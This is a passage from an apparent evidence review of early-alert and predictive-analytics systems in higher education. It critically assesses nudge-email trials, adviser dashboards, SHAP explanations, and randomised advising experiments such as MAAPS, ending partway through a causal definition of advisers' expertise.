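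The University of Staffordshire ran the most direct test of sending a message against sending none. It checked first-year students' attendance three times in the term, and its student app sent a notification with links to wellbeing and careers support to those in the treatment group whose attendance over two weeks had fallen below 60%. In that group, 327 students fell below 60% at least once and got a notification, while 333 in the control group fell below it and got none. Baraki and colleagues found no significant difference in attendance, logins or use of support services. They found weak evidence that students who got the notification were more likely to move on to the university's next tier of support, which is for persistent low engagement. Because of a data error, some students didn't get their second notification, so the trial may understate the effect.

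Northumbria University randomised 13,122 students into three groups. It used a wellbeing questionnaire filled in at enrolment to identify at-risk students in one group, and a model's estimate of each student's chance of continuing to identify them in another. At-risk students in these two groups got an email about either online self-help or one-to-one support, and the other students in them got a general email. The third group got no email. Neither method led more students to refer themselves to support services or changed how many withdrew. The main comparison seems to be between whole groups, in which only 10% to 16% of students were at risk, so a benefit to those students would be hard to detect.

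Across the Northumbria trial, 3,093 students counted as at risk on the questionnaire or the model, but only 261 on both. If the two measures were unrelated, about 200 students would have met both criteria by chance. The model is therefore a poor way to find unhappy students, but it was built to predict leaving, and this result does not show that it does that badly.

Baraki and colleagues suggest that money problems or academic difficulties may cause both low wellbeing and low engagement. If so, a link to a wellbeing service is the wrong thing to offer many of these students. One East Anglia student had spoken to a wellbeing adviser but found it little help because the problem was long-term and academic. Staff at Northumbria liked the emails but said they needed more resources to meet students' needs.

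### Do people succeed where emails fail?

In the same month, TASO published a second report, *Evaluating wellbeing interventions with small cohorts* (Avard, Remnant and colleagues, 2026), on support given in person. It covers gym and art sessions at St Mary's University in Twickenham and one-to-one coaching for students from ethnic minorities at Leeds Trinity University. The report concludes that support built on relationships strengthened students' sense of belonging and made them more willing to ask for help. Wonkhe compared the two reports and argued that personal contact can create a sense of belonging that an email cannot. This argument is easily oversimplified into the claim that nudge emails don't work and human contact does.

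Researchers evaluated the emails by comparing the records of hundreds or thousands of randomly assigned students. The coaching studies were much smaller. At St Mary's, researchers interviewed 20 students who had chosen to attend the sessions, and funding limited the Leeds Trinity coaching to 30 students. Neither study had a comparison group or used methods that give precise estimates of effect size. Students who sign up for coaching may already be re-engaging with their studies. Wonkhe acknowledges that the numbers were small and that such schemes are difficult to run on a larger scale.

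The phone calls at Nottingham Trent and Sheffield Hallam are a further reason for caution. They were also human contact, and the students interviewed there spoke warmly of them too, yet the trials found no gain in engagement over an email. Interviews alone would have made the calls look like a success. A single phone call from a stranger is very different from months of coaching, and proper trials of intensive advising have found some large effects. But TASO's two 2026 reports show only that links to wellbeing services did not measurably help students with low attendance, and that some students valued personal support. They cannot show that personal support works where emails do not.

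### Where automated messages have helped

An earlier review, summarised in TASO's *Learning analytics*, found that support prompted by learning analytics can be effective but depends heavily on context and design. *How an Artificially Intelligent Virtual Assistant Helps Students Navigate the Road to College* (Page and Gehlbach, 2017) reports one of the best-known positive results, from a randomised trial at Georgia State University. The system texted new students over the summer about the tasks they still had to complete before enrolling, and answered their questions. Students assigned to the texts were 3.3 percentage points more likely to enrol on time.

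These messages dealt with easier problems than the British ones. Each was about a definite task, such as submitting a form, which a student who had merely forgotten could do straight away. A student who has missed three weeks of classes because of debt or depression cannot solve the problem by following a link. But even simple reminders do not always work. *Nudging at Scale* (Bird, Castleman and colleagues, 2021) reports two trials that encouraged more than 800,000 American students to apply for financial aid and found no effect on enrolment or on the aid they received. The texts at Georgia State may have done better partly because they came from the student's own university and drew on its records.

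### Harms, documented and feared

Some students react badly to being flagged. At Sheffield Hallam, a few said that the text message announcing a call had made them anxious, although it told them not to worry. In the second round, some were irritated and began the call by explaining that they were attending their classes. Staff at Staffordshire described one student who was angry and wanted to know why the university was watching. Other Staffordshire students found the engagement data in the app confusing. This evidence comes from callers' notes and a handful of interviews, so nobody knows how common these reactions are.

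Low engagement often has a cause outside the student's control. Sheffield Hallam's callers noted physical and mental illness, family problems, money worries and trouble with commuting. A caller who hears that a student is ill can change the conversation and refer the student to someone who can help. Students in the email-only group presumably had similar problems, but they all got the same template. An email about not "fully engaging" could be painful for a student whose mother has just died. This harm is plausible, but the trials have not established it.

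A student who already doubts that she belongs at university might also take the message as confirmation and give up. The Staffordshire trial is mildly reassuring, because the notification did not significantly reduce attendance compared with no notification. But an average can hide a few students who were discouraged, especially if the message encouraged others.

Nottingham Trent's check with tutors is meant to prevent some of these mistakes. When an alert goes off, the system emails the student's personal tutor, who can stop the message to the student. This works only if the tutor knows what has happened to the student and reads the email promptly, since the message goes out the next morning.

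## Reports and dashboards that present predictions to staff

A college can show the prediction to an adviser and let her decide what to do, instead of messaging the student automatically. She needs to know which student is at risk and of what, how certain the estimate is, which data it is based on and what might help. The table gives three versions of a report on the chemistry student from the earlier example, who has a risk score of 0.42. The details are invented.

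| What the adviser needs | Bare score | Score with reasons | Score with reasons and missing data marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | "High risk: 0.42" | 42% chance of not enrolling next year (college average 10%) | Same |
| Main reasons | None | No logins for 12 days (+20 points), one failed module (+12 points) | Same |
| Certainty | None | None | Based on 38 similar past students, of whom 16 left |
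| Gaps in the data | None | None | Chemistry moved its materials to a new site, and the model does not count logins there |
| Possible next step | None | Ask the student why he has stopped logging in | Ask the department whether he is active, then decide whether to call |

With the bare score, the adviser can only ring and ask how things are going. With the reasons, she will probably ask why he has stopped working, which will annoy him if he has been using the new site. The last version prompts her to check first whether he has. It also shows how rough the estimate is. With only 38 similar students, the true rate could plausibly lie between 28% and 58%.

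### Testing a dashboard on practice cases

*LADA* (2019) describes a dashboard of the same name that helps an adviser plan a student's next semester. Each time the adviser adds or removes a course, the software recalculates the student's chance of passing the whole set. It finds past students with similar grades and course loads, and if 8 out of 10 passed, it shows 80%. For a student with an unusual record, it uses a broader group so there are enough people to compare.

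The dashboard also rates the quality of its own predictions, using the Brier score:

BS = (1/*N*) Σ (*f* − *o*)²

Here *f* is the predicted probability, *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, and *N* is the number of predictions. A prediction of 80% adds 0.04 to the sum if the student passes and 0.64 if the student fails, so a lower score is better. Someone who always predicted 50% would score 0.25. The dashboard turns the score into a label from "very poor" to "excellent". This is more than most tools offer, but the score summarises past predictions and would not reveal a problem like the chemistry student's missing logins.

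The designers tested LADA at one European and one Latin American university, with 14 trained advisers and 12 students with no training in advising. These students were not new advisers, so the comparison gives little evidence about junior staff. Each participant planned a semester for three real but anonymised students: one doing well, one with some difficulties and one who had failed many courses. They did this both with their university's usual tools and with LADA.

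Trained advisers considered a median of 2 possible plans with LADA and 1 with the usual tools. For the student who had failed many courses, the median with LADA was 3 at the European university and 2.5 at the Latin American one. The paper's conclusion that decisions can be better founded "at no extra cost" is too strong. The study found no significant difference in the time taken, but with so few participants, a test can easily miss a real difference, and people at the Latin American university spent longer on each step when they used LADA. The study also did not test whether the plans were better for students.

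Trained advisers at the European university usually sketched a plan before they looked at the prediction, and they felt more confident with their usual tools. The untrained participants felt more confident with LADA. They added courses one at a time and watched the prediction, trying to get it as high as possible. This could produce a poor plan, since an easy way to raise the chance of passing everything is to take fewer or easier courses. *LADA* cites an earlier study with a similar result, in which four advisers used a simpler dashboard over 15 sessions. Experienced advisers glanced at the screen when they needed it, while inexperienced ones followed it through the whole session.

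Training may not be the whole explanation. At the Latin American university, where professors do the advising, both groups were equally confident with either tool. The two sets of trained advisers also differed over the quality rating. Both thought it important to show, but when asked on a five-point scale whether it had influenced their decision, the Europeans gave a median of 1.5 and the Latin Americans gave 4.

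### Dashboards in everyday use

ESPOL, a university in Ecuador, added new modules to the dashboard its advisers use when they plan a semester with a student. *Adoption and impact of a learning analytics dashboard supporting the advisor—Student dialogue* covers 172 advisers in 34 programmes and compares 4,481 advising sessions in 2019, after the change, with 4,747 in 2018.

A study of this size is well suited to measuring whether advisers adopt a tool and feel supported by it, but it is much weaker evidence of an effect on students. Results can change from year to year because courses, exams or students change. The study also had 6% fewer sessions in the second year, so different kinds of students may have attended. ESPOL could have got a clearer answer by introducing the modules in a few programmes at a time, in random order, and comparing those programmes with the ones still waiting.

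Kyte and colleagues also compared advising before and after the launch of a dashboard of student risk factors at the University of Arizona. They surveyed the same 58 advisers in 2017 and 2018 and found no measurable change in how proactive the advisers were or how much they discussed students' wider development. Only 33 of the 58 said they used the dashboard. The survey relied on advisers' own accounts and was small enough that it could have missed a modest change. Still, the university had offered workshops and promoted the tool, so the result suggests that giving advisers more information may not change how they advise.

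### How software produces reasons

A model may combine hundreds or thousands of decision trees, too many for an adviser to read through to find out why a student's score is high. Developers therefore use a second calculation, called a feature attribution, to divide the score among the inputs. A common method, SHAP, is based on Shapley values, a way of sharing a payout fairly among cooperating players. In SHAP, the inputs are the players, and the payout is the difference between the student's score and the average score.

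The average risk in the chemistry student's college is 10%. Suppose the model would predict 26% if it knew only about the missing logins, 18% if it knew only about the failed module, and 42% if it knew both. The missing logins then add 16 points if the calculation brings them in first (26 − 10) and 24 points if it brings them in second (42 − 18). SHAP takes the average, which is 20. The failed module adds 8 or 16 points, which averages 12. Together they account for the full 32 points between 10% and 42%. With more inputs, the rule is the same:

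contribution of input *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

*S* is the set of inputs that the calculation has already brought in, and *v*(*S*) is the prediction based on them.

A simulation lets the adviser change something about the student or the plan and see how the prediction changes. *AdVizor*, by Weagant, Zhao and colleagues, describes such a tool at Ontario Tech University in Canada. The adviser enters the courses a student wants to take. The software then generates many possible sets of grades and estimates how likely the student would be to stay at the university with each one. Each set appears as a dot on a line from "Withdraw" to "Success", so the adviser sees a spread of outcomes instead of a single number.

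Four advisers tried AdVizor in ten mock sessions, with students playing invented characters. A researcher had to step in to help in six of the sessions. In one session, the adviser started with four courses, and many of the dots were near the "Success" end. When the adviser added a fifth course that the student wanted, some dots moved towards "Withdraw". The adviser tried other combinations and chose one that kept every dot on the successful side without requiring very high grades. All four advisers said they would use such a system, but Weagant and colleagues had recruited them through their own professional circle and acknowledge that these advisers were more open to predictive models.

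Researchers in Flanders combined reasons and simulations in two dashboards for advising people about to start university, and tested them with 13 participants. The combination helped participants compare the model with their own ideas about why students succeed, and it affected how much they trusted the model. This is useful if it leads people to question a doubtful prediction, but the test was too small and exploratory to show whether they would give better advice.

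### Why a reason is not a cause

*Unpacking the Black Box* (2026) applies several explanation methods to a dropout model and aims to produce "actionable insights for student retention". This hope is common because, if the screen shows that missing logins add 20 points to a student's risk, getting the student to log in looks like the remedy.

However, the 20 points measure how much missing logins change the model's prediction. The chemistry student may have stopped logging in because he is in debt and has taken night shifts. If his adviser persuades him to open the site every day, his score will fall to 18% and he will still be in debt. A simulation has the same weakness, since changing "no logins" to "daily logins" only shows what the model predicts for students who log in daily. In an example from Weagant and colleagues, the dots for less successful students go with poor marks in mathematics,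 and the adviser concludes that the student should concentrate on that course. This may well be good advice, but the plot cannot show what extra hours of mathematics would achieve or how much the student's other courses would suffer.

In *The Facts Behind the Prophecy*, Talamás-Carvajal, Ceballos and Hilliger (2025) trained dropout models on the records of about 69,000 students at the Tecnológico de Monterrey, a private university in Mexico, and used SHAP to explain them. One of the ten most important inputs was whether a student was in the university's academic support programme. The university requires students to join because they are already in difficulty, and Talamás-Carvajal and colleagues suggest that the input reflects this existing risk. An adviser who read the input as a cause might conclude that the programme drives students out, but the programme could be helping these students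 a great deal and still predict dropout.

They also surveyed 34 mentors and tutors to see whether the model's explanations matched professional experience. The paper's notes for practitioners give a 90% match, but its results section reports a match on four factors out of six. This is weak evidence because the comparison asked whether each factor mattered more for students in the programme or for other students, and random guessing would get at least four right about a third of the time. Two of the four matches also depend on the semester. For example, first-semester grades mattered more for other students, as the mentors expected, but third-semester grades mattered more for students in the programme.

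Even if the model matched the mentors' views about dropout perfectly, both could be wrong about its causes. The mentors did agree that the model lacked information about students' psychological and emotional wellbeing, which they said would be hard to obtain because it is so personal.

Attributions are still worth showing to advisers because they can expose a data error, as with the chemistry student's logins, or reveal that a model relies on something it should not, such as race. They also give the adviser something specific to ask about. "I see you failed a module last term. What happened?" is a better opening than "Our system says you are at risk", and the student's answer may include the cause that the model could not identify.

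### The Open University's tutor dashboard

The best-documented dashboard for teaching staff is the Early Alert Indicators dashboard at the Open University, a British distance-learning university. It is known in research as OU Analyse. It gives tutors predictions about their own students, whom they cannot watch for signs of trouble in a classroom.

In a presentation on the tool, Whitelock (2024) reports that about 7–8% more students pass when their tutors use the dashboard regularly than when they do not. She also reports that retention of ethnic minority students rises by about 10% with its use, and that retention increases the more tutors use it. One of the samples behind these claims covered 559 tutors and about 14,000 students on 15 courses.

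The dashboard may not have caused these large differences, because tutors decide for themselves how often to use it, and those who check it every week are probably more conscientious in other ways. Suppose that half of all tutors are very committed and 72% of their students pass, compared with 60% for the other tutors. Suppose also that 80% of the committed tutors use the dashboard regularly and only 20% of the others do. Then about 70% of regular users' students will pass, compared with about 62% for tutors who use it less, even if the dashboard has no effect. Differences in commitment would also make retention higher among students whose tutors use the dashboard more.

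Another study in Whitelock's presentation covered 59 tutors and 1,325 students on nine first-year courses. It found that the best predictors of passing were a tutor's use of the dashboard and a student's best previous score. Including previous scores makes it less likely that the tutors who used the dashboard regularly had stronger students, but it does not rule out that they were better tutors. The university could find out more by randomly choosing some tutors to receive training or reminders and comparing their students' results with those of other tutors' students.

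Such a test would also show whether the university can persuade more tutors to use the dashboard. Low use limits what any dashboard can achieve, however good its predictions are. Talamás-Carvajal and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which 42% of teachers were actively using predictive tools three years after their introduction. Another 20% had tried them and stopped, 18% had heard of them but never used them, and 19% had never heard of them.

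### Reports to course teams

Predictions can also go to the staff who design and run a course, who usually need a summary of the whole course more than a list of names. Adding up all the students' risk scores gives the expected number of failures. If 400 students have an average score of 0.20, that number is 80. When the scores are well calibrated and students' results do not affect each other, the actual number should fall between about 64 and 96 in 19 years out of 20. The model can therefore predict the total for the course quite precisely even when each student's result is very uncertain.

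If 130 students fail, the cause is more likely to be something that affected many of them at once, such as a badly set exam or a change in the teaching. Unlike most advisers, a course team can respond by moving a deadline, rewriting an assignment or adding a revision class. These changes may help students whom the model never flagged.

The comparison can also hide a long-standing problem with a course. If a confusing assignment has caused 30% of students to fail every year, a model trained on that course's records will predict that 30% will fail again, and the report will show nothing unusual. The team would do better to compare its students with similar students on other courses.

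Little is known about whether these reports lead to changes in teaching. Researchers in learning analytics seldom test changes of any kind. Talamás-Carvajal and colleagues cite a review of the field's main journal and conference, which found that only 11% of papers described an attempt to intervene in the learning environment. A university could learn more by sending the reports to a random half of its course teams, then recording what every team changed and how many students passed the following year.

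## Caseloads and routines reorganised around alerts

Messages and dashboards change little about how advising is organised. A college can go further and reorganise advisers' work around alerts, usually by giving some advisers fewer students, setting dates in the term to review those students, and agreeing which office handles which problem.

California State University, Fresno tried such a routine in 2017 for second-year students with middling grades. *Using Technology to Redesign College Advising and Student Support* (Miller, Cohen and colleagues, 2020) reports that students in certain courses had previously received alerts only in week 7. Under the new routine, alerts went out in weeks 5, 7 and 10, and a student mentor called those who got one. The university also blocked every student in the scheme from registering for the next term's courses until they had met an adviser for an hour.

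A routine like this also needs a referral path and a rule for closing cases. For example, an adviser might find that a flagged student cannot pay for a textbook and refer her to the financial aid office. In the systems that Miller and colleagues describe, both offices could see the referral and whether the student had followed it up, but advisers typically had to log in to check because the software did not notify them. A referral could therefore go unread for weeks. A good closing rule would keep the case open until the student has had help or said she does not need it.

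All this work takes time. An adviser with 150 students can meet each of them three times in the hours that an adviser with 450, as at Forsyth, needs to meet each student once. But a college needs three times as many advisers to reduce caseloads from 450 to 150.

### The MAAPS trial

The largest test of this approach is Monitoring Advising Analytics to Promote Success (MAAPS). It ran at the 11 large public universities that then made up the University Innovation Alliance, a group that tests ways to help more students graduate. Georgia State led the project and drew on its own advising reforms. *MAAPS Advising Experiment* (Rossman, Kurzweil and Lewis, 2023) reports the final results for Ithaka S+R, the research organisation that independently evaluated the project.

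In summer 2016, Ithaka S+R randomly assigned 10,946 new students to MAAPS or to a control group. All came from low-income families or were among the first in their family to go to university. The final analysis covers 10,037 students and excludes those who proved ineligible, opted out or died.

Each MAAPS student got a dedicated adviser, and most advisers started with 150 students or fewer. The adviser regularly reviewed the student's degree plan, received alerts when the student departed from it, and contacted the student to sort out the problem. MAAPS students could also use the university's normal advising, which was all the control group had. Normal advising usually meant larger caseloads, shorter meetings and less outreach.

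Ten of the universities stopped after three years, when the federal grant ran out. Georgia State continued, but Rossman and colleagues give two end dates, spring 2020 and spring 2022.

Ithaka S+R's *MAAPS Advising Experiment*, which covers the first four years, reports "significant or near-significant" gains on secondary outcomes after two and a half years at three sites: Georgia State, Oregon State and Purdue. By the end of the fourth year, the gains at Oregon State and Purdue had faded. At Georgia State, MAAPS students had a grade average 0.16 points higher than the control group's and had earned nearly six more credits, or about two courses, according to Ithaka S+R's *Four Years Later*.

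The table gives the main results. "Persisted" means a student had graduated or was still enrolled at least half time, at any institution. The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if MAAPS had no effect.

| Site and outcome | Control group | MAAPS group | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 sites: graduated within four years | 42% | 43% | 0.260 |
| All 11 sites: graduated within six years | 70% | 70% | 0.692 |
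| All 11 sites: persisted to year six | 77% | 76% | 0.113 |
| Georgia State: graduated within six years | 61% | 68% | 0.018 |
| Georgia State: persisted to year six | 72% | 77% | 0.122 |
| UC Riverside: graduated within six years | 78% | 77% | 0.722 |
| UC Riverside: persisted to year six | 85% | 80% | 0.060 |

Across all 11 universities, MAAPS did not raise graduation or persistence. Because the study had about 5,000 students in each group, its results make an average gain in graduation of more than two percentage points unlikely. Arnold Ventures, a foundation that helped fund the later follow-up, reviewed the study and judged its findings valid.

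The fall in persistence at the University of California, Riverside came mainly from having fewer students still enrolled without a degree in spring 2022, with 20 in the MAAPS group compared with 38 in the control group. Rossman and colleagues could not explain it. They count any *p*-value below 0.10 as significant, but this result would not be significant at the more common threshold of 0.05.

The MAAPS evaluators think poor implementation, the early end of the programme and the pandemic probably explain the lack of an overall effect. Eight universities gave students a MAAPS adviser in addition to their existing one. The existing advisers questioned why the new ones were there, and students preferred to see the adviser they knew. At four universities, between a third and a half of MAAPS students had not met their MAAPS adviser in person by the end of the second year. Six sites lost staff,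 which pushed caseloads well above 150. A few sites had no working alert system for the first half of the programme, and at others advisers had to search the data for problems themselves.

These problems are good reasons to expect a weaker effect, but the trial did not test whether MAAPS would have worked without them. They are not unusual, and a college that copies MAAPS can expect some of them, so the overall result is probably a better guide for that college than a result from a site where everything went well.

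### Picking out the successful sites

The University Innovation Alliance's *Proactive Advising* gives a much more favourable account. It reports that, as of autumn 2019, five campuses showed positive results, which were statistically significant at the three that had followed the programme most closely. The gains were in grades and credits. Those three campuses had all kept caseloads at 150 and used alerts, regular degree planning and a consistent calendar of outreach.

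The Alliance does not define a positive result. If it means any difference in favour of MAAPS, five of 11 campuses is about what chance alone would produce, because a programme with no effect would come out ahead at roughly half its sites. The three significant sites are presumably Georgia State, Oregon State and Purdue, and two of those lost their gains within a year.

The six-year results illustrate the same danger. Rossman and colleagues ran 22 tests, covering two outcomes at each of 11 sites. At their 10% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about two significant results. They found two, a positive effect on graduation at Georgia State and a negative effect on persistence at Riverside. A reader who looks only at the Georgia State result could easily credit the university's practices for what may be chance.

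Still, the Georgia State result is stronger evidence than that count suggests. The university had its own randomised control group, so the comparison is fair, and it was the obvious place to expect success before anyone saw the data. If MAAPS had no effect anywhere, the chance of a gain in graduation this strong at one or more of the 11 sites would be about 9%. The gain is probably real but may well be smaller than seven points. The group sizes give a 95% interval of roughly 1 to 13 points, and estimates noticed for being large tend to be too high.

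It is harder to establish that good implementation caused the gain. Georgia State was one of only two sites where the MAAPS adviser was the student's sole adviser. The other showed no significant gain, and Rossman and colleagues attribute this to its having two advisers instead of the planned three and no alert system in time. They may be right, but a similar explanation could be found for almost any site that fails. In autumn 2018, each of the 11 site teams rated how fully it had implemented the programme. A fairer test would check whether the effect on graduation rises with those ratings across all the sites.

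The gain at Georgia State came almost entirely from Black students, whose graduation rate was 70% with MAAPS and 55% without. For other students the rates were 69% and 68%. Rossman and colleagues suggest that Black students benefited because they got more of the programme. However, Black students had only about 10% more interactions with advisers than other MAAPS students (23.3 against 21.2 over four years), which seems too small a difference to explain such a large gap. Ithaka S+R added Black students to its list of subgroups only for the four-year report, so the finding needs confirming elsewhere. Georgia State did not use race in its alert models, and Rossman and colleagues found no sign that advisers had steered Black students away from science and technology. In spring 2020, 16% of Black students in the study were taking those subjects, the same share as other students.

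### More contact without better results

Fresno's new routine was part of another set of randomised trials, run by the research organisation MDRC and the Community College Research Center. The other two sites were Montgomery County Community College in Pennsylvania and the University of North Carolina at Charlotte. All three sites already had advising software. In each trial, half the students got the usual service and half got two terms of more intensive advising built around the same software, with more messages, earlier alerts and compulsory meetings. The What Works Clearinghouse's *WWC review of this study* (2021) gave the research the US government's top rating for design.

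The colleges changed their routines. Students heard from staff more often and had slightly more meetings with advisers, and at two of the colleges more students received early alerts. Advisers also had a new guide with open questions about careers and life outside college, but Miller and colleagues found that their meetings were much like those in the control group. After four terms, students in the new scheme were no more likely to be enrolled than the control group and had earned no more credits.

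At one college, the students had earned slightly fewer credits. The most likely reason is the block on registration, which was supposed to bring students in for advice but also kept some of them from signing up for courses. A few MAAPS sites had also blocked registration to get students to meet their advisers. Colleges that want to do this should probably make sure advisers have enough free appointments before registration opens.

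The Charlotte trial also had a faulty risk model. The university wanted its first group to be students with a low predicted chance of graduating, but an error gave many students the wrong probability. Some students who got the extra advising may not have needed it, which would make any benefit harder to detect. The error cannot explain the result at Fresno, which chose students by grade average and credits rather than with a model.

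### How an alert routine breaks down

Much of the new routine at Curtin University in Australia never worked as designed. In 2024 the university ran a randomised trial of extra support for second- and third-year commerce students. The trial was completed, but Ho, Carson and colleagues (2026) write in *Post-trial review report* that it "did not progress as planned", and they are unusually frank about why.

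The routine had three flags. Students got the first flag in week 4 if they had clicked on a course site fewer than 15 times in three weeks, had failed or were repeating a course, or had conditional academic status. They got the second for missing an assignment and the third for failing one. In the second semester, the team flagged 901 of 1,800 students and randomly assigned them to a control group or to one of three groups that received light, medium or intensive support.

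Timing was the most serious problem. Students had until the end of week 10 to withdraw from a course, so they needed help before then. Only 57 of the 313 assessments had final marks by week 10, and 33 of the 108 courses released no marks at all before week 11. The third flag could not work in those courses, because nobody yet knew who had failed. The second flag could also arrive too late, because the data came in occasional snapshots and some students had handed in the missing work by the time the message reached them.

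The data were also unreliable. The learning platform showed the wrong academic status for some students, which produced false flags, and staff had to look up the correct status in another system. Many phone numbers were out of date. The trial was meant to measure the effect on withdrawals, among other things, but the team discovered only at the end of the second semester that the student records it had permission to use did not accurately show who had withdrawn.

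Responsibilities were unclear too. Course coordinators controlled when marks came out, but the trial team waited until week 8 to ask them to announce the release. Most then did, and the team found more of the students who had failed. Other parts of the university were also contacting students in the control group, and the team could not keep track of this. Ho and colleagues conclude that a central team should manage the data and watch for patterns across courses, while teaching staff, whom students know and trust, should do more of the contacting.

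Pass rates were 89% in the control group, 90% with light or medium support and 91% with intensive support. None of the differences was significant, but the trial was far too small to detect such differences reliably. It had about 225 students in each group and would have needed about 3,500 for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 89% to 91%. The pass rates also exclude students who withdrew, so support could raise them just by persuading struggling students to drop a course.

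Most of the flagged students would have passed anyway, since only 11% of the results in the control group were fails. That is still nearly double the faculty's average of about 6%, so the flags did pick out students at higher risk. The rule about clicks came from first-year courses, where it had worked well. During the trial, the team looked at past records and found that early clicks did not reliably predict how older students would do.

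### Indiana's routine

Indiana University's Indianapolis campus moved its deadline for instructors' reports to the start of week 4, which avoids part of Curtin's timing problem. *Partnering for Impact* (Downey, McLaurine and colleagues, 2026) is the institution's own account of how the campus connects its predictions to advising, written by the staff who built and ran the system.

Early in the first term, a model identifies new students likely to end the term with a grade average below 2.00, or C. The strongest predictors include school grades, unmet financial need and a difficult set of courses. Advisers try to see new students between weeks 2 and 7, and are especially persistent with those the model identified. After that, they follow up on low activity in Canvas, the online learning platform, and negative reports from instructors. By week 4, a student's performance in Canvas predicted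 the term's results better than any information the campus had at the start.

The campus records these students as "First Year Beginner Outreach" to avoid stigmatising them. Curtin had learned that labels can stigmatise after students objected to being called "academically at-risk". Indiana also does not tell advisers why the model flagged a student, so that they will not form low expectations. However, knowing the reasons can help an adviser spot a data error or start a useful conversation. This drawback is probably small here, since advisers try to meet every new student anyway and can see current coursework.

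Downey and colleagues compared the students picked in autumn 2024 with similar students from the three previous years. The 2024 group had fewer D and F grades and was more likely to stay at the university, but it also had more withdrawals and incomplete courses. Downey and colleagues suggest that advisers may have sensibly told students to drop courses they were about to fail. If so, some of the improvement in grades came from students not finishing courses.

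The 2025 results were less encouraging. After the campus added better financial data, the model picked 34.5% of new students, down from 42.0%, and the students it picked had slightly lower grades and persistence than those picked the year before. Downey and colleagues think the new model was better at finding the students in most difficulty. This is plausible, and they could check it by applying the new model to the 2024 students. Without that check, they are taking worse results as a sign that the model has improved, even though they took better results as a sign that the strategy works.

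The campus has stronger evidence for one part of its routine. *Incorporating an LMS learning analytic into proactive advising* (Rust and Motz, 2026) reports a randomised trial with 458 students who had not yet been admitted to a major. Advisers used a score of Canvas activity to decide which students in the treatment group to contact. According to Unizin, the university consortium that now distributes the score to its members, the score used only assignments due, assignments submitted and minutes of active use.

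Students in the treatment group had term grades almost a third of a point higher than those in the control group, and fewer of them failed, withdrew or got a D. Rust and Motz also report an "80% higher likelihood of persisting". Unizin's account confirms that this refers to odds rather than probability. If 80% of the control group stayed, for example, their odds of staying were 4 to 1. Raising those odds by 80% gives 7.2 to 1, so about 88% of the treatment group would have stayed. That would still be a large gain for such a cheap measure.

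The trial was small and took place on one campus, where the lead researcher had developed the score. A later scheme on all nine Indiana campuses emailed inactive first-year students and alerted their advisers. Unizin reports that this reduced F grades, based on an initial analysis.

### What the prediction contributed

Georgia State's 2012 reforms combined alerts with extra advisers, so their results cannot show which of the two helped. Suppose that 60% of a college's students graduate under the old system, 61% with alerts alone, 66% with smaller caseloads alone and 68% with both. A trial comparing the old system with the full package will find a gain of eight points, and the college may credit the software even though most of the gain came from the extra staff. To separate the two effects, the college would need to compare all four groups.

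None of these trials had all four, but the Georgia State site does offer a clue. Rossman and colleagues point out that its control group also received proactive advising based on data, only less intensively. MAAPS students there were therefore getting more attention from an adviser with fewer students, on top of a system that both groups shared. The seven-point gain is better evidence for that extra attention than for prediction. Good alerts may have helped the advisers to use their time well, and Rossman and colleagues single out the quality of Georgia State's alert tools, but the trial did not test this. (These are the advisers whose meeting notes Schechtman and colleagues analysed.)

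*Early warning systems for more effective student counselling in higher education* (Plak et al., 2021) comes closest to testing prediction alone. It reports a randomised field experiment at a large Dutch university, in which an early-warning system gave student counsellors information about each first-year student's risk. The predictions were accurate, but counselling with this information neither reduced dropout nor improved grades. Plak and colleagues suggest that counsellors may also need feedback they can act on and recommended ways of helping students.

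The trial by Rust and Motz suggests the opposite, but its treatment group got extra outreach as well as a score, so the outreach may explain the result. Outreach does not always help, however. Schwebel, Walburn and colleagues (2012) followed 501 students at an urban state university for four years and randomly chose half of them to receive advising outreach every term. Those students saw advisers more often, but there was little evidence that more of them stayed enrolled. The Canvas score may have made the difference at Indiana by showing advisers whom to contact and when, but the two trials involved different students, staff and outcomes. A fair test would give both groups the same amount of outreach and only one of them the score.

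Extra staff time does not guarantee results either, as the other ten MAAPS sites found. Programmes that change more of a student's experience have produced much larger gains. MDRC's *Comprehensive Approaches to Student Success* reports that ASAP, an intensive support programme at the City University of New York, raised three-year graduation by 18 percentage points, and that three Ohio colleges that copied it gained 16. ASAP does not need a risk score to work. A college that can afford either a prediction system or a programme like ASAP has much better evidence for the programme, though it will cost far more per student.

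## What advisers know that the model does not

In an example that Schechtman and colleagues based on a real case, a student at Georgia State told her adviser that a medical condition stopped her from walking far. The adviser helped her choose courses that interested her and met in nearby classrooms, and she got good grades that term. A risk model could not have suggested this plan, because it had no data on her health.

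Cases like this are the main argument for discretion, an adviser's freedom to decide whether and how to act for an individual student. To find out how common they are, Schechtman and colleagues studied the logs of the MAAPS advisers at Georgia State, the one site where the programme seems to have raised graduation rates. The advisers recorded 5,269 meetings, marked which of 20 kinds of intervention they used in each, and wrote 1,888 free-text comments. The main test excluded students with missing data, which left 424 students and 3,507 meetings. Two changes in a later revision of the paper weaken its case for advisers' expertise.

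### When an action counts as expert

The paper describes each decision with four variables:

- *X* is the administrative data available to an algorithm, such as school grades and test scores.
- *U* is context that affects the student's outcome but that only the adviser learns, such as the medical condition.
- *A* is 1 if the adviser takes a particular action and 0 if not.
- *Y* is 1 if the student's outcome is good and 0 if not.

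*X* and *U* can both influence the adviser's action, *A*, and all three can influence the outcome. An action is "expertly targeted" if it meets three conditions. In the formulas, do(*A* = 1) means that someone sets *A* to 1, as in an experiment, rather than observing students who happened to get the action.

1. The action is effective, so it improves this student's chances:
P(*Y* = 1 | do(*A* = 1), *x*, *u*) > P(*Y* = 1 | do(*A* = 0), *x*, *u*)
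2. The action is targeted, so the context makes the adviser more likely to take it:
P(*A* = 1 | do(*U* = *u*), *x*) > P(*A* = 1 | do(*U* = 1 − *u*), *x*)
3. The action is heterogeneous, so it helps students with this context more than similar students without it:
P(*Y* = 1 | do(*U* = *u*, *A* = 1), *x*) − P(*Y* = 1 | do(*U* = *u*, *A* = 0), *x*) > P(*Y* = 1 | do(*U* = 1 − *u*, *A* = 1), *x*) − P(*Y* = 1 | do(*U* = 1 − *u*, *A* = 0), *x*)

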